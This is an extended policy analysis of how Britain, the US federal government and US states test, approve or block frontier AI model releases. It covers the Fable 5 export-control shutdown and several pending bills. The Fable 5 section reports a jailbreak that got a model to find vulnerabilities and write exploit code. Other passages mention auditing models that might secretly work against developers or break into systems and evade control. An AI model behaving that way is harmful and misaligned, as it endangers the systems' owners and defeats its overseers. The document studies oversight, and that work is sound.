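Before the September refusals, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI and data, had called for a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical work but thought it was cut off from any body that could act on the results.

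Two parliamentary committees then reached similar conclusions. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has members from both Houses. It reported in September that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, or to block releases that carry unacceptable risks. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also says that the British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly after it is deployed, and that they make users responsible, not designers. The committee wants a single regulator and an AI bill that places heavier duties on riskier systems and models. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that this regulator would set codes of practice and impose sanctions, and that everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights.

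The second report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), deals more directly with frontier models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, published it on 18 November. The MPs call AISI's work invaluable but find that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". They also find that it does not guarantee that developers disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

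That last point may be the most important of the three, because AISI could get every model it asked for and still fail to persuade the developer. Companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

The committee lists ten gaps in British law and wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the main proposals:

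- **Access to models:** the law would give public bodies the power to obtain access, and developers of designated high-risk systems would have to let independent evaluators in.
- **Evidence before release:** those developers would have to substantiate their safety claims in an assessment that outsiders scrutinise before deployment, and to reassess the system when its capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially.
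- **Internal deployment:** safeguards would apply during development, and the regulator could pause high-risk training or testing.
- **A power to stop:** the regulator could delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

The last proposal would create a power to block a release, without requiring approval for every release. The compulsory assessment brings it closer to an approval system, because a developer that had not produced one presumably could not lawfully deploy the system. The proposal on internal deployment goes further than most product law, which barely covers products that never leave the factory.

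The committee does not want AISI to become the regulator. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate body would enforce the rules. This partly answers the argument from trust, since AISI's scientists would not be the ones who punish a company. I doubt it answers it completely, because a developer will know that a bad result from AISI could reach the regulator, and may become more guarded with both. But the September refusals showed that developers may withhold models even from a body with no powers, so Britain has no guaranteed candour to give up in exchange for a legal right.

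Most developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese, and the MPs concede that these developers are beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. A UK regulator could forbid a service in Britain but would find it much harder to pause a training run in California.

The committee also had some difficulty arranging to meet AISI. On 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director that it had only just received a response to a meeting request made almost two months earlier, and that members were unavailable on the proposed date. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. The dispute was about scheduling, but it concerned a body that answers to Parliament through ministers and whose remit is not defined in statute.

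### The bill that has not arrived

The government once agreed that Britain needed such a law. In January 2025 it told an earlier committee that it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). A year later, a speaker in the House of Lords who worried about heavy-handed rules complained that ministers had stalled and that companies did not know what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The delay has therefore annoyed people on both sides of the debate over regulation.

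Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, but the bill had still made no progress by the autumn, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a backbench MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but it lacked the government support that such bills usually need to pass.

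Burnham has since become much more outspoken about the danger. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point. He cited a letter in which AISI warned him that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. AISI also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

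His response was mainly international. He wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, under which people could step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he "asked" the companies to be transparent and is "offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the system is still voluntary. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes the domestic legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The bill would help a hospital withstand an AI-assisted attack, but it does not cover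 whether a developer may release the model.

### What the British preference amounts to

British law does not favour intervention before release. Narayan said in a written answer in April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", which is later than market entry. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's pre-launch duties on frontier developers, and nobody there has a specific power to block a release.

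The British government can urge a developer to hold back a model but cannot block its release. Suppose AISI finds a week before launch that a model's safeguards fail, and the developer disagrees. AISI can press its case and warn ministers, who can call the chief executive, alert the intelligence services or tell businesses to prepare, as they did after Mythos Preview. A company that cares about its reputation or wants to sell to the British government may well give way. If it does not, it releases the model as planned, and British regulators can then deal with the banks, hospitals and other organisations that use it.

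## American government review before release, voluntary on paper

The US government also tests frontier models by agreement with the developers, and President Trump's June 2026 order on such tests rules out licensing. But ten days after he signed it, a letter from the Commerce Department led to all users losing access to a frontier model, which no British minister could have done.

### Testing by agreement

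Voluntary testing continued after President Biden's executive order was revoked in January 2025, a move that signalled a lighter approach to regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. CAISI's forerunner signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and has reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations. It is not clear from that total how many evaluations came before a release, or whether any led a developer to change its plans.

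These agreements put CAISI in much the same position as AISI, with access but no authority. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the June order as the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models. This slightly overstates the change, because CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, was already doing this work. The order brought in the White House and the intelligence agencies.

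### The order of 2 June 2026, clause by clause

Trump nearly signed a slightly stricter version of the order in May. The White House had already invited top AI executives to the signing, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. It postponed the ceremony, planned for 21 May, over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness, and Trump signed the revised text privately on 2 June, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

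The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of people to consult.

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) covers frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency. Commerce has only a consulting role, although its CAISI has been testing the companies' models the longest.

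The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, but the order does not require it to.

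This test should measure danger more directly than the EU's count of computing operations, but a developer cannot apply it alone and learns the results only "as appropriate". It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

If a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's secrets. Under the order, this period is counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Several summaries instead describe a review before public release, which usually comes later.

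For example, a developer might plan to give a model to a dozen security companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Government access could begin at the start of September, three months before the public launch. The order does not specify how to count the days if a developer releases a model to the public without a restricted release first. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed the model over three days in advance would still comply.

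The government and the developer then choose together which trusted partners get the model early, so the government has an interest in distributing the model as well as containing it. Another part of the order directs officials to help federal agencies, state authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. A medicines regulator does not normally help a manufacturer choose its first customers, but the American government wants defenders to find vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers do.

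The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. It has no procedure for a disagreement between the NSA and a developer, and no step at which an official approves or rejects a model. The omission is deliberate. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

Section 3(c) reassured developers, but it limits only what officials may do under section 3. Under section 5, the order does not impair the authority that departments already have by law, and nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. So a department could still use an older power over technology against a model, and the developer could not rely on section 3(c) to stop it.

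### The framework finalised in August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the administration did not publish it.

Anthropic published a list of its commitments at the end of June. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, so that officials could test them before broad release. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the testers, supply computing power for government research, and quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the August framework includes the same commitments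 for other companies.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because publishing it would show foreign governments what American officials look for and let developers train models to score below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because an attacker would gain nothing from knowing how long a review normally takes, who sees the results or what a developer may do if it thinks the NSA is wrong. Outsiders currently cannot find out any of this.

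### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

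The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

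On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

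The letter took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. A company that already checked its customers' passports could have kept the models running for Americans, so the shutdown was worldwide partly because of how Anthropic signed up its users.

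Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The administration says that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

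Anthropic's comparison is a strong point if it is accurate, since it makes little sense to withdraw one model for something competitors' models also do. But the company had an obvious interest in the result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used export control law, which was written mainly for physical goods, software and technical know-how. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known time the US has used these powers in this way (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Members of Congress told Lutnick in a letter of 18 June that it seemed to be "a significant new application" of the department's authority (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

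The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department's export bureau tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can act quickly because it does not have to publish a rule first or give other companies a chance to comment, which explains how a model could go from general release to global withdrawal in one evening.

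Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both provisions that the letter cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter required licences for all foreign nationals and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It gives Commerce broader authority, but the department still has to show that there is an export to control.

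Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's parameters would probably qualify. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the parameters. The export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

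Commerce could answer that access to a model gradually leaks the technology. In distillation, a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. The essay replies by comparing distillation to the reconstruction of ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a customer's computer, but the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make ordinary software a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

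The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal argument, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make controlled items. The directive did not use that argument, since it named the models themselves and identified no such items. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the directive's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June.

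These doubts made little practical difference in June. A developer facing criminal penalties will probably comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did. The government can use a power that a court might eventually reject to keep a model offline for weeks, which is a long time when competitors are releasing new ones.

### How access returned

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included major American companies and government agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence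 requirements if circumstances changed, Axios reports.

Four days later, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, longer than the two weeks in the title.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks harmful requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, one part of the Commerce Department was praising protections that had not kept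 another part from acting against the model.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. The word "approve" is striking because the administration's order had ruled out preclearance four weeks earlier. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but thought the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

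Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The June order requires the NSA director to consult several other officials just to decide that a model is a covered frontier model, yet Commerce could cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to one without a comparable process.

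Fable 5 is a weak example of prevention before release because the government acted after launch. Officials had helped test the safeguards before launch, but later changed their minds because of information from another company. The earlier tests may have missed a serious weakness, in which case early access did not protect the public, or the weakness may have been minor and the government overreacted. Anthropic's evidence favours the second explanation, but the first cannot be ruled out while the government keeps its reasons secret.

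The Commerce Department did something close to a recall, then something close to an approval. It could do so because neither model was open-weight and both ran on computers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company complained that it had received a letter on a Friday evening without a detailed explanation. The EU's procedure is untested but looks better by that standard, because the Commission must at least find an apparent breach of the Act before it orders an interim measure.

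### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next federal step was again voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No court can enforce the accord's safety standards, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton, a Trump loyalist*.

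A few days later, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If that period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

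Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. The task force's charter calls for it to address threats without overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton's model is aviation, where he said the country promoted both the industry and its safety. The comparison is awkward for an administration that opposes licensing, because the federal regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers.

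The accord originally contained promises without dates. On 3 December, the task force met the signatories and set some, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for controls that check whether models enter computer systems "in unexpected ways".
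- **By 31 January 2027,** each company is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. None of the listed steps requires a company to give officials a model or wait for their answer before a release. The June order addresses only what a user could do with a powerful hacking tool, but the accord's controls are also meant to catch a model that breaks into systems on its own.

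OpenAI's agreements with four independent assessors show what outside auditing might look like in practice. It signed them on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. For example, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data, to check whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

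OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi finds this plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but objects that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo should still see more of a model's development than a government tester who receives a nearly finished version up to 30 days before its first release. Apollo's reports will inform OpenAI and the public, but no official has to act on them.

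### Whether releases now wait for federal consent

A Senate bill would require approval before the release of advanced models. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, said that this would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If this is right, the United States already requires release approval in practice, although the president's order disclaims any such requirement.

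Some evidence supports this view, and the best of it comes from Anthropic's models. In June, the government decided who could use Mythos 5 and when Fable 5 could return. Axios reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it said it was coordinating with the government on wider access. On a smaller scale, one of OpenAI's models also went through government reviews, which the company called unsustainable. The White House later reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

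This evidence does not show that every frontier release needs permission, and no published rule requires it. *United States*, by the lawyer Tam, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and lists mandatory evaluations before deployment among proposals that have not yet become law. The White House request reportedly concerned who else could test the models, and it is unclear whether it obliged the companies to delay their launches. Outsiders cannot check whether the August framework adds an informal expectation of consent.

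A developer can most likely still lawfully release a frontier model without asking the federal government, but would be taking a serious risk if the model was unusually good at hacking. Commerce has shut down such a model before and could try again, so the developer has a strong reason to wait until officials are comfortable, even if nobody formally tells it to. Transformer's description may fit such models fairly well, but the public evidence does not support extending it to all frontier models.

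Hashim (2026) had written in October, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, that a draft bill from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. His argument assumes that the government already has some legal means of prevention. That assumption is difficult to dispute after June, although the export powers were not designed for this purpose and may not survive a court challenge.

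An informal need for government consent could be worse for a developer than a licensing law. A licensing law would normally specify what the applicant has to prove and how long the office may take, and would allow appeals against refusals. A developer waiting for informal approval has none of these protections, and the public cannot see why officials approved a model. Unlike a general licensing rule, though, the informal arrangement has the advantage that developers of less dangerous models can ignore it.

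### What the states require at release

Several states have gone further than Washington by passing binding laws, though these mostly require developers to publish and report information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. According to Tam's summary, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. This report resembles the EU's model report, except that it is public.

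New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, which a developer cannot satisfy just by describing its own precautions. Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers. (Some of these state rules also touch on models that a company uses only internally.)

None of the duties that Tam describes requires the state to approve a release, and none expressly lets a state official block a model. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company whose models reach hundreds of millions of people. The duties may still influence a release, because California's attorney general can hold a developer to the safety framework it has published. But a developer that publishes an honest report describing a serious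 danger and launches the model the same day has met the duty to publish, and the state has no obvious way under these rules to stop the launch. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

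## Proposals that a state must approve a model or may block it

Disclosure laws like California's do not let a government stop a model's release. People who think such laws are not enough want a public body that can. Some want that body to approve every frontier model before release, while others want it only to have the power to block one. By December 2026, both ideas had reached Congress, and the heads of several AI companies had proposed their own versions.

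### Why supporters want a binding power

Switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. An attacker who used it to get into a hospital's network is still in the network after the shutdown. Releasing a product and fixing it later makes sense if mistakes are easy to reverse, but if they aren't, waiting keeps a choice open. A company can still release a model it has held back, but it cannot take back one that strangers have already copied.

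Competition also makes developers wait too little, even when they mean well. Suppose a month of extra safety work would cost a developer $200 million in customers lost to rivals, and has a 2 percent chance of preventing a cyberattack that would cost other people $20 billion. The expected saving is $400 million, so the work is worth doing. But a developer that expects to pay only a tenth of any damage would expect to save itself only $40 million, so it launches without doing the work. Courts could in theory make it pay in full, but the victims would have to prove which model the attacker had used. A rule that holds every rival to the same test also reduces the business a developer loses by waiting, since customers have fewer alternatives.

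Promises are also weak, as Britain discovered in September when AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the international standards set by the Basel banking committee and the Financial Action Task Force worked because anyone who ignored them faced consequences. Where compliance is voluntary, he thinks the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard", according to the South African news site TechCentral.

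These arguments support letting a state block dangerous releases more than they support requiring developers to get approval for every release, including harmless ones. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the power to block it quickly may work nearly as well as required approval, because an order issued after release can still limit the damage. The case for approval is much stronger for open-weight models, because an order issued even a day after release has almost no effect.

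### How approval works for medicines

The usual example of release approval is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new drugs. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the FDA its plan for testing the drug on people. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold. In early trials, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Later trials may involve thousands of people, whom researchers usually assign at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. The company then submits the full results, and the FDA's own staff reanalyse the data and may inspect the factory. This review often takes most of a year. An approval covers particular uses, and the company has to keep reporting side effects.

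So if the FDA doesn't respond, a company may start a trial but may not sell the drug. Silence once allowed sales too. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She was still asking when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

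*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, considers whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. Licensing without serious required experiments therefore does not meet the definition.

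Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for AI. A regulator has to know what product it is approving. A pill is the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for and can estimate how often they occur, whereas nobody can yet list the possible harms of a frontier model or estimate their probabilities. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient who takes it, while harm from a model can spread to people who have never used it. Responsibility may also be divided among the developer, the firm that adapts the model and the firm that runs it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they think governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

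In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that an official who approves a model may be approving only one part of an AI system. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and what they can do also depends on how much computing power runs them. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, as American law already does with banks and insurers. Regulating companies need not rule out approving models, though, since the FDA inspects factories as well as reviewing drugs.

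The Ada Lovelace Institute is more hopeful in *Safe before sale* (2023), which proposed FDA-style regulation of AI, with checks at several points in a model's life. Developers would have to show that their models are safe. The proposal depends on a regulator that examines the critical evidence itself and has enough funding, for instance from compulsory fees, to stay independent. It also requires access for outside researchers and continued monitoring after release.

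The burden of proof and the staged checks should carry over to AI fairly easily. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview already looks a little like an early drug trial, although it has no comparison group and the participants are large companies rather than patients. The regulator is harder to copy, because the FDA has thousands of staff and many decades of practice, which CAISI cannot match on its small budget.

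### Bills under which a release has to wait

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's system. Developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. The regulator would rely on private verification organisations to assess models, much as the FDA relies on trials it does not run.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended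 actions that their models take against other people, so they could no longer ignore most of the damage in the invented example above. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, a very long time in this field. The power to issue emergency orders would apply almost at once. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, which would set up a federal process for testing models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).)

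The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory but limit its length. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release, and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

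This is close to the American drug law of 1938. The deadline protects developers from an office that never answers, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. Kelsey could restart the clock by asking for more data, whereas a reviewer with a firm limit of 60 days would have to base any objection on the evidence available. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the bill, wants government staff to do the reviews because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. The NSA has the clearances, but it may not have enough people.

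Other bills would require developers to submit their models to the government. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid the deployment of models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in an Energy Department testing programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty as $1 million a day and notes that open-source releases count as deployment. Warner's bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA a model's parameters at least 21 days before introducing it. The minimum fine is $100,000 for each day the model stays available. That comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could treat as a business expense unless the government charged much more.

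### Bills under which the government has to step in

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without permission but give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to block a model. The July version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed private verifier to assess its safeguards continuously. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

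The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's release, internal use or development. The order could bar only certain users from the model, or apply only until the developer adds a safeguard. It would normally also cover modified versions and new models trained substantially on the restricted model's answers, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a slightly different copy.

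The procedure starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but before a final order is issued, the court can hear only constitutional claims. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge weighs the evidence.

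The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is "imminent".

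Fathom's concern is reasonable, but the wording may be more flexible than Fathom suggests. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the Secretary could argue that a material risk exists today even if the disaster would come months later. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, and a court might agree.

Fathom also praises the bill for making verifiers accountable for what happens in the real world. That accountability would come almost entirely from the licensing system. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But people harmed by the model could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

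The bill's emergency procedure would also restrain the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June action against Fable 5 on that ground would have to follow the procedure. However, a Secretary could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

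### What the AI companies want

Anthropic's draft bill would restrain officials further. Politico reported in October that the company had been showing it to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the damage thresholds are the same as FRONTIER's, but the risk must be foreseeable and imminent and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the leading developers have disclosed no incident that came near those thresholds.

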